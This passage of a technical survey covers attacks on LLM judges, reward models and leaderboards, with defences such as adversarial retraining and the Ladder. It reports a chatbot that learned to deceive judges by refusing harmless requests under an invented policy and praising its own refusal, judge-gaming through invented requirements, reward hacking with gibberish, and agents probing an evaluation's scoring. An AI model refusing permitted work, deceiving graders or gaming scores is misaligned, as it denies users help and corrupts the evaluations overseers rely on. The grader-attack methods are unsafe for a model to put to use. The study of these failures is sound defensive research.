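They had more success with a language model that rewrote every answer in a plain style before grading. This cut BITE's lead over the original answers from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.4 to less than 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Much of BITE's gain therefore came from style or luck rather than better content, but the test can't separate the two because the rewritten answers were also graded again. Rewriting also hurts honest users, since the original answers lost 0.6 points on Arena-Hard.

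### Is pairwise judging safer?

Some evidence suggests that judges are harder to attack when they compare answers. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the short universal phrases worked much better on judges that grade single answers than on judges that compare two. A comparing judge may see the attacked answer first or second, and the same phrase has to work in both positions.

RobustJudge and BITE also had lower success rates in pairwise tests, but their definitions of success make those tests harder. For single answers, BITE had to raise the grade by one point, and it succeeded on at least 94% of them. In pairwise tests, it had to change the judge's verdict between two answers, and it succeeded 65–79% of the time.

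Li and colleagues also report that an attacked answer generally wins less often when the judge chooses among more candidates, with the sharpest drop from two to three. Some of that drop is expected by chance, since a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

Other studies find comparisons easier to manipulate than separate scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges like but that don't improve an answer. These reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those implied by separate scores. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) likewise reports that comparing answers amplifies judges' biases. One possible reason is that superficial differences stand out more when the judge sees two answers together.

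A judging format that resists a single manipulated answer could still give more useful feedback to an attacker who tries many answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Direct comparison raised its effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. This improvement would help such an attacker as well as honest users.

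Some of those extra verdicts may be noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to judge the same pairs repeatedly. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and the preferred answer often changed between runs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that preferences can also be circular. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, an attacker who starts with A and always keeps the winner can end up back at A.

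BITE's pairwise tests don't show the net result of these effects, because the attacker could compare her drafts only with a fixed answer, not with each other as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks.

No one appears to have published a direct test of which format helps a searching attacker more. Such a test would run the same search in both formats, with the same edits and number of queries, and let the attacker compare her own drafts. People, and judges not used in the search, would then grade the final answers to check whether they had really improved.

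## Reward scores and best-of-n choices

The standard formula for reward models, in which the gap between two rewards sets the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other, is called the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the choices people made. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard loss for one pair, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce (log is the natural logarithm):

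loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the predicted chance

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is two points higher than the other answer's, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. In the second case, training pushes the preferred answer's reward up relative to the other's about seven times as strongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between two rewards and keeps falling as the gap grows, so it does not limit how high rewards can go. Few people compare gibberish with a good answer, so the reward for gibberish is mostly extrapolation.

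### The best of 16

Suppose a service has its model write 16 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Each reward is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the returned answer's expected reward is 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5.

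Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the 2.5 gain in reward, or 1.25. The user gets a better answer than a random one, but the reward overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

With errors like these, more candidates always help. But suppose that one answer in 1,000 also hits a flaw that adds 10 points to its reward:

| Candidates | Winner's reward without the flaw | Winner's quality without the flaw | Winner's quality with the flaw |
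|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the flaw, and a candidate that does is almost always selected, regardless of its quality.

An attacker who can supply a candidate doesn't have to wait for this to happen. If she enters one answer with a quality of −3 and an error of +10 against 15 ordinary ones, its reward is 7. It loses only about six times in a million, so the service almost always picks an answer far worse than a random one.

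In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the size of rare errors matters in a similar way when a developer trains a model to get high rewards. If errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are rare enough, harder optimization keeps improving quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while its answers are no better than before. They sampled rewards from two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, which is reassuring about ordinary answers. However, random samples are a poor guide to what a deliberate search can find.

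### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers often describe the strength of a best-of-n choice with this formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the answers best-of-n chooses differ, as a group, from the model's ordinary answers. It is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under ordinary sampling, averaged over the chosen answers.

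The formula follows from the winner's rank. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single sampled answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, and the density is n·u^(n−1). Over the winners, the log of that density averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for n = 16.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL, although many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is usual for long texts.

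The KL formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. A reward model that gave every possible answer an arbitrary fixed number would produce the same KL as a perfect one. A low KL therefore shows that the winning answers resemble what the language model normally writes, but not that they are good.

Sampling limits the damage because the model has to write an answer before the reward model can pick it. Choosing the best of n answers can make any given answer at most n times more likely. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B would overrate. Llama 2 would write the best sequence they found about once in 10^582 attempts, so in practice a best-of-n service using that model would never return it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also concludes that, for a broad family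 of reward distributions, best-of-n avoids the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. These limits don't protect a service that accepts candidate answers from outside.

### Three kinds of exposure

How much a best-of-n choice helps an attacker depends on who writes the candidates and who sees them. For n = 16:

| What the user can do | What one choice reveals | Queries to test a flaw that the model hits once in a million answers |
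|---|---|---|
| See only the winner | One answer that beat 15 unseen ones | About 62,500, without seeing the losers |
| See all 16 answers and the choice | 15 comparisons between the model's own answers | About 62,500 |
| Submit the 16 candidates | 15 comparisons between answers of her choice | One, if she already suspects the flaw |

A user who sees only the winner knows that it probably scores higher than most of the model's answers, on average 16/17 (94%) of them. But she can't tell whether accuracy, length or a flaw in the reward model decided the choice. She could learn the reward model's preferences by comparing many winners with unselected answers from the model that wrote them, if she can get any, but this would be slow.

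If the attacker also sees the rejected answers, she can train her own reward model on the comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss, and search that copy for errors without querying the service again. However, the comparisons cover only answers that the service's model tends to write, where the original reward model is probably most reliable. On other kinds of answers, her copy may have different flaws from the original.

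An attacker benefits by far the most when she can submit the candidates herself. Each choice still gives her at most four bits, the same as when she sees all the service's answers, but she decides what those bits are about. She can use the choices for hill climbing by submitting her current best answer and 15 edits of it in each round. Her gains then accumulate, whereas a service that writes its own candidates starts afresh with every batch. She can also submit text that no chatbot would write.

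A service that writes its own candidates may still unintentionally accept candidates from a user if she writes the prompt and can get the model to repeat text she supplies.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested an attacker who has only black-box access to a reward model, submitting candidates and getting exact scores back. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn high rewards, but a fixed scrambling step turned its answers into gibberish before the reward model scored them. Each training step used 512 scores.

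The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how accurately reward models judge answers. The researchers tried two ways of scrambling the text on 100 prompts. An attack succeeded if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

| Input | Average reward | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | Not applicable |
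| Gibberish, first method | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second method | 43.78 | 100% |

The first method's 16-point lead over GPT-5 implies, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that people would prefer the gibberish with odds of about ten million to one. The random tokens serve as a control, showing that nonsense normally scores badly, so the high rewards must come from patterns that the search found. Testing this reward model only on random text would not have revealed the problem.

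Bukharin and colleagues looked for readable answers that a reward model overrates. Their attacker also trained a language model, but paid it for answers that scored high on the target and low on a second reward model. The disagreement served as a clue that the target was wrong. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking answer in a pair and human annotators preferred the other one. Each percentage comes from about 50 pairs:

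| Target | Replacing words with synonyms | Training for high reward alone | Training for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Training for high reward alone often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so it rarely counted as an attack here. A contestant who only wanted a high score would be satisfied with those answers and wouldn't need the second reward model.

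Each target reward model had a different weakness. One gave overly high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another gave high scores to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so an attacker exploiting one of these weaknesses would mostly need access to the targeted reward model.

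Some reward models grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on mathematics. Rephrasing a solution barely changed its reward, which suggests that these models lack the usual bias toward style. But one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, still gave high rewards to solutions that the researchers had attached to the wrong questions.

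Tiwari and colleagues then used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. On the smallest model, Skywork 1.5B, the average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95 out of 1. On Skywork 7B, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and on the Qwen model it fell. They suggest that the attack failed on Qwen because a solution's reward is the reward of its worst step, so improving one step isn't enough.

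That resistance didn't carry over to a different search, in which they trained a small language model for high rewards alone. With the Qwen model, it learned to avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing. With the Skywork model, it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Rewards rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the final answers were right. The problems came from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and were probably too hard for the small model, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them.

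### Repairing the errors

Developers can use successful attacks as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary answers, labelled the attacks as rejected, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained on the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although their best results were only slightly better. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

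Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The repaired reward model was tested only against the kind of attack that supplied its training data, so it may still fail against others.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining. The method uses the reward model's internal features to detect and correct rewards that change when an edit leaves the meaning intact. Developers calibrate it on edits they make themselves. It also works on some edits outside the calibration set, but the paper leaves entirely new families of edits to future work.

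A service that picks the best of its own model's answers can build a defence into how it chooses. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The method lowers an answer's reward when the prediction is poor, because the answer is then probably unusual. On school mathematics problems, standard best-of-n became less accurate once n grew too large, while the cautious version kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts how strongly the selection favours high rewards, so that it stops before quality declines. An attacker who submits her own candidates could still search for text whose features the second network predicts well but whose reward is too high.

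### When training does the searching

A reward model's errors can do damage without any attacker, because training a chatbot on its scores already searches for answers with high reward. Training reinforces any high-scoring answer, even if the reward model scored it too highly.

Training is more powerful than a single best-of-n choice because it changes what the model writes next. Suppose a model learned to write exactly like the winners of a best-of-16 choice, and a developer repeated this for five rounds. Each of the final model's answers would then be equivalent to the best of 16^5, or just over a million, answers from the original model. If answers with a particular flaw always won, a flaw that originally appeared in one in a million answers would now appear in about 65% of them.

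Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human preferences were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose with the square root of KL and then declined.

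In the best-of-16 example, with independent normal errors, the winner's quality also grows roughly with the square root of KL, but it never falls. The errors in the experiment that showed the decline must therefore have had more extreme values than normal errors, or been linked to quality. Developers often add a penalty for high KL to keep a chatbot close to its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this penalty didn't improve the gold reward that training reached at a given KL.

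### Training against judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether language models that reason before giving a verdict are harder to exploit as judges. Their setup was like Gao and colleagues', with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its judgments, then trained chatbots to get high scores from those models.

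With judges that didn't reason, the chatbots reached almost the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores collapsed, which is the familiar pattern. A larger judge only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores rose as well, but the best-scoring chatbot had learned to deceive judges. This chatbot, based on the small and now very old Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmless requests, invented a policy that prohibited them, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found this in all of them. The judges already had instructions to give very poor marks to text designed to win a high score, and further changes to the gold standard's instructions didn't help.

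The researchers also trained a chatbot against a judge that only compared pairs of answers. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat. The chatbot learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, so that a judge would mark down the other answer for missing them. Training on comparisons alone was therefore enough for the chatbot to learn to deceive judges.

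Liu and colleagues then tested both chatbots on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. The scores, which include a correction for style, are roughly win rates:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
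| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The chatbot trained on comparisons nearly matched o3, a far stronger model, and scored well above GPT-4.1, which did the judging. It did much better on hard prompts than the chatbot trained on scores, but the judge used to train it was also twice as large (8 billion parameters rather than 4 billion), so the result doesn't show that comparisons are easier to exploit than scores.

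GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, so limiting access to it would not have prevented this. The chatbots found their tricks on judges that imitated a different model, and the tricks also worked on GPT-4.1. The imitation seems to have mattered, because when judges learned only from the gold standard's verdicts and not its reasoning, the chatbots fooled their own judges but not the gold standard.

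Searches like this take a lot of computation. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, half of them for the judge, and used at least 1.2 million judgments. Training on comparisons takes roughly six times as long on the same hardware, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. An outside attacker would struggle to send that many queries to a commercial judge unnoticed, but a developer routinely makes them during training.

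The training algorithm reinforced whatever scored well, so these chatbots learned to deceive a judge without being instructed to and without needing to know how the scoring worked. AI agents can also investigate a scorer deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

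## Leaderboards and hidden tests

Contestants on a public leaderboard can learn something about the hidden test behind it with every submission.

In a typical competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, the organisers publish the test questions but keep the labels (the correct answers) hidden. Each submission is a list of predicted labels, and the leaderboard ranks teams by the share they get right. A contestant can work out hidden labels by comparing the scores of different submissions. To limit this, Kaggle calculates the public leaderboard from one part of the labels and picks the winners with the rest.

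Ranks alone can be enough to recover hidden test labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows no scores. The attacker submits random guesses from one account and the same list with one label changed from another. Whichever account ranks higher has that label right. The lower account then copies the better list, changes another label and submits it. If it moves into the lead, the change was right. If not, the attacker undoes it. This is hill climbing with pairwise comparisons. Each submission settles about one label, as long as the leaderboard always ranks a list with one more correct label higher.

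### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that makes faster progress at first:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than chance.
3. For each question, take a majority vote of those lists, and submit the result.

Zheng's version also uses the lists that score below 50%. Inverting every label in a list turns a score of 49% into 51%.

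Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and the attacker submits 400 random lists of answers. On average, a list gets 2,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its score is typically about 25 above or below 2,000. After she flips every answer in the lists that scored below half, the 400 lists average 2,025 right, or 50.6%, which is slightly better than chance.

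On each question, an average of about 202.5 of the 400 votes are then correct, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is therefore correct on about 60% of the questions, which gives the combined list its score. In general, with k random lists and n labels, the expected score is roughly Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Random submissions | Score on the 4,000 public labels | Score on other labels |
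|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 69% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 79% | 50% |

The attacker has learned nothing about the task, since she never looked at the questions. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, the public score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, which fits the formula. Blum and Hardt's original version, which discards the lists that score below half, would reach about 57% after 400 submissions.

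The majority vote does much better than the luckiest single list, which would score about 52.3%. Changing one label at a time would reach only about 55% after 400 submissions, but it would recover every label after about 4,000.

The attack uses only one bit of each reply, whether the score was above or below half, although an exact score carries about seven bits. If the attacker also gave more weight to lists that scored further from 50%, the result would improve only a little, to about 62%.

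Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack either. If the leaderboard showed scores in steps of 1.6 points (50.0%, 51.6% and so on), about 270 of the 400 lists would show exactly 50%, and she could ignore them. The remaining 130 or so are the most informative, and a vote among them would score about 61%, slightly more than before.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only when she clearly beats her previous best. For each submission, the leaderboard does the following:

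1. Calculate the score on the hidden labels without showing it.
2. Compare it with R, the contestant's best displayed score so far.
3. If it beats R by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make that the new R.
4. Display R.

If the best score is 71% and a submission must beat it by one point to change the display, scores of 64.2% and 71.9% both leave the display at 71%. A score of 72.4% raises it to 72%.

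Random lists soon rarely produce new scores. Even without a margin, the hundredth list has only a 1% chance of beating the previous 99, so the reply carries 0.08 bits. Over 400 random lists, the attacker can expect six or seven records, and learning which lists set them gives her about 33 bits in total. The same 400 submissions to the ordinary leaderboard gave her 400 bits, even when she used only one bit per reply.

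Blum and Hardt measure leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. True accuracy means accuracy on the whole population of questions, of which the test is a sample. For k submissions and n labels, ignoring constants, they prove these limits:

Ordinary Kaggle rule, under the boosting attack: at least √(k/n)

Ladder, under any attack from one account: at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

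Going from 40 to 4,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.1.

The proof counts the histories of displayed scores that a contestant could see. With a margin of η, the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it rose and to what value describes the whole history. There are therefore relatively few possible histories. Each history leads to one next submission, and a large enough test is unlikely to give any of these submissions a badly wrong score.

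This guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem bounds the error at somewhat more than 20 percentage points, over twice the 10 points that the boosting attack gains on the ordinary leaderboard.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They attacked both kinds of leaderboard with 4,000 public labels, changing the attack on the Ladder to combine only the lists that set records. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest of that many random lists would produce. They also re-scored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Honest contestants would have lost little, but that contest also had little overfitting to prevent.

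### Ways around the Ladder

An attacker can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. Each account's first submission always gets a score, so the Ladder then works like an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng's version of the error bound is proportional to the cube root of the number of accounts, so using eight accounts instead of one doubles the bound.

A second weakness affects the version that Blum and Hardt used in their experiments, which sets the margin with a significance test. The test requires a smaller gain when the new list closely resembles the previous best. If two lists differ in only two labels, the margin is about 1.4 labels, so correcting both passes the test. Zheng exploits this by swapping a 1 and a 0 in each submission. Many of the resulting tiny gains pass the test, so the search can continue. A fixed margin of one point would block each of these gains.

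An attacker can sometimes make larger gains by building on the last submission that improved the score. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) did this with simulated data in which none of the 1,000 measurements was related to the outcome. They submitted models that each used one measurement and kept the measurement that last improved the displayed score. They then tried adding each of the others to it, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The public error fell to about 0.4, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. The attack took roughly 10,000 submissions against about 40 public test cases, so it shows what can happen when the test is small and submissions are unlimited.

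Larger tests reduce the error, but slowly. Zheng's rule of thumb is that the number of labels needed is one divided by the cube of the error, which is 1,000 labels for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 over 400 submissions would take more than 10 million labels once the theorem's constants are included. Zheng notes that these are upper limits and that the Ladder may do better in practice.

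*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that better mathematics can't improve the cube rule much. This limit applies to any leaderboard that displays something close to the actual test result whenever it updates a score. The argument relies on an attack that keeps getting informative replies from the leaderboard. Suppose the attacker already knows the answers to a quarter of the questions because they are easy. She first answers them wrongly on purpose, then corrects a few at a time, so that each new submission is close to setting a record. Her random guesses on the hard questions decide whether it does, so she learns something about the hidden labels from each reply. If each record must beat the last by one point, she could set about 25 records this way.

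Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its error bound for n labels is 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), so an error of 0.01 takes about 100,000 labels instead of a million.

Hardt tested the noise by simulating a majority-vote attack in which every submission got a noisy reply. Noise three times as large as the normal spread of random scores mostly neutralised the attack. For 4,000 labels, that noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. By the same calculation as before, it cuts the public score after 400 submissions from 60% to about 53%. But an attacker with ten times as many submissions could still reach 60%, and noise of 2.4 points would hide many real differences between good contestants.

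### AI agents as contestants

AI agents that do machine learning research also test one model after another on the same hidden data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus on a stricter version of the Ladder, in which the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

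Strict limits on submissions also made the guarantee more useful. With 5,000 test items, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the bound on the error was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the last.

These agents tried a range of approaches and had no instructions to game the test. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on fresh data. Those agents overfitted by using the data directly, so the experiment doesn't show what a determined agent could do with one-bit replies.

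*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes brought no improvement on fresh data. The paper's own method revealed to the model only which change, if any, the system had adopted, and required stronger evidence as the search went on. None of the changes adopted under this method was a false improvement, and the final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best rival method's. The result doesn't show how much of this came from restricting feedback and how much from raising the standard of evidence, because the method did both.

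### Private testing of AI models

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if no one uses its feedback, because luck helps decide who comes first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The top two of 173 models both scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. A slight drop in a leader's score on a fresh test may therefore reflect earlier luck rather than gaming.

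A developer can add to this luck by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

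The boosting attack combines many submissions, whereas private testing lets a developer pick the best one (best-of-n selection). Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, and many of Meta's variants were tested at the same time. Their findings therefore show that Meta could have selected its best variant, but not that it used one variant's results to design the next.

The paper and Arena give different estimates of how much this selection raises a score. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that any developer could test variants under a policy it had published in March 2024.

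In a real test of the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising, as Arena pointed out. But a developer who can choose the highest score benefits from the error. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. More votes per variant would reduce the effect, which is consistent with Arena's lower estimate.

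Fresh votes also reduce the error in a variant's score. If the score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would cut the error to about 7 points, assuming that old and new votes count equally. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, but it marks the released model's score as preliminary until there are enough fresh votes.

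However, fresh votes don't correct for voters' tastes. A variant that wins because people like its tone or formatting will probably keep winning with new voters, even if its answers are no better. In terms of the formula for graders, more votes average out the noise but leave the bias. Llama 4 shows how a developer can aim for those tastes. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model was a version customised for human preference. (Fake votes can also raise a model's rank, but they change the result directly and don't require any feedback from the leaderboard.)

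Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

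## Which output designs leak least

An operator can change how much an attacker learns from each answer while still answering honest users. The table below compares nine designs. Under improvement-only release, a user learns only whether a new candidate beats her own previous best, as in the stricter version of the Ladder. An attacker can move an adjustable reference by a known amount and compare her candidate against it, as with the offset in bisection.

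| Design | Ceiling per answer | Does the attacker pick the candidates? | Adjustable reference? | Do repeats remove fresh noise? | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, 0 to 100 with two decimals | 13.3 bits | Yes, one | Not needed | Yes | None |
| Score rounded to the nearest ten | 3.5 bits | Yes, one | Only if users can add an offset | Yes | Small differences disappear |
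| Ranking of 8 | 15.3 bits | Yes, all 8 | Yes, if she can include items with known scores | Yes | No distances between candidates |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 bit | Both, unless the operator picks the rival | Yes, if she can choose rivals with known scores | Yes | No absolute grade |
| Winner only, out of 8 | 3 bits | All 8, or none if the service writes them | As for a ranking | Yes | No order among the losers |
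| Pass/fail answer | 1 bit | Yes, one | Only if users can move the threshold | Yes | No sign of how close a failure came |
| Improvement-only release, no score | 1 bit | Yes, one, against her own best | Partly, by starting with a poor candidate on purpose | Partly, since a lucky repeat counts as an improvement | No feedback on small gains |
| Delayed or batched result | Same as the answer it delays | Same | Only between batches | Yes, even within a batch | Waiting, and fewer revisions |
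| No result | 0 bits | Yes, but she learns nothing | No | No | No feedback at all |

An output that can leak more information doesn't always help an attacker more. If an edit raises a draft's score from 71 to 72, the rounded score stays at 70, but a pairwise comparison can detect the gain. Zhang and colleagues found that their vision model's comparisons detected small improvements that its ratings missed.

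### Who picks the candidates

A pairwise comparison helps an attacker most when she supplies both candidates, because she can compare each new draft with the old one. The operator can prevent this by choosing what each draft is compared with. Suppose a grader compares each essay with one drawn at random from a large pool and tells the attacker only whether hers won. A draft that is better than 60% of the pool wins 60% of the time. If an edit raises her win rate to 61%, she needs about 19,000 comparisons of each draft to detect the difference reliably. An error-free judge that compared the two drafts directly would reveal which is better in one comparison.

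Honest users also learn little from a single win or loss against a random essay. The design therefore suits services that collect many comparisons before reporting anything, as No More Marking does.

The protection weakens if the contestant can see which essay she faced. She could record how each rival does against her drafts, estimate its rank, and use it as a reference later. A single fixed rival is riskier still when her drafts are close to it in quality, since a small edit can reverse the verdict. BITE, the restyling attack on judges, usually changed the verdict in its pairwise tests against a fixed rival.

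### Rounding and leaks through other fields

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, attacked seven decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. The attacker tried to get a particular wrong answer by adding text to one field of the evidence. Three of the models rounded their probabilities to two decimals, so an option with a probability below 0.5% appeared as 0.00 and the attacker could not see early progress towards it.

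The search got around this by at first favouring edits that lowered the leading option's probability. Once the target's own probability was large enough to show, the search favoured edits that raised it instead.

An attack succeeded if it forced the chosen wrong answer within 256 queries, on a decision the model had originally got right. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which rounds to two decimals, 88.2% of attacks succeeded. Across all seven models, the success rate ranged from 31.6% to 99.4%, and the median number of queries in a successful attack ranged from 17 to 72. Rounding to two decimals does not stop this search. Birur and colleagues did not attack the same model with finer and coarser rounding, so how much two-decimal rounding slows the search is unknown.

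Attacks on gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface succeeded 76.5% of the time, or 59.9% when the model reasoned first. An interface can affect how a model processes a question as well as what it returns, so the difference in success rates between interfaces doesn't measure the value of the probabilities alone.

Coarser rounding hides more small changes in a score, but only when the score isn't close to a rounding boundary. If a score is just below a boundary, a tiny improvement changes the rounded value. An attacker can look for an input that scores near a boundary and test small changes from there.

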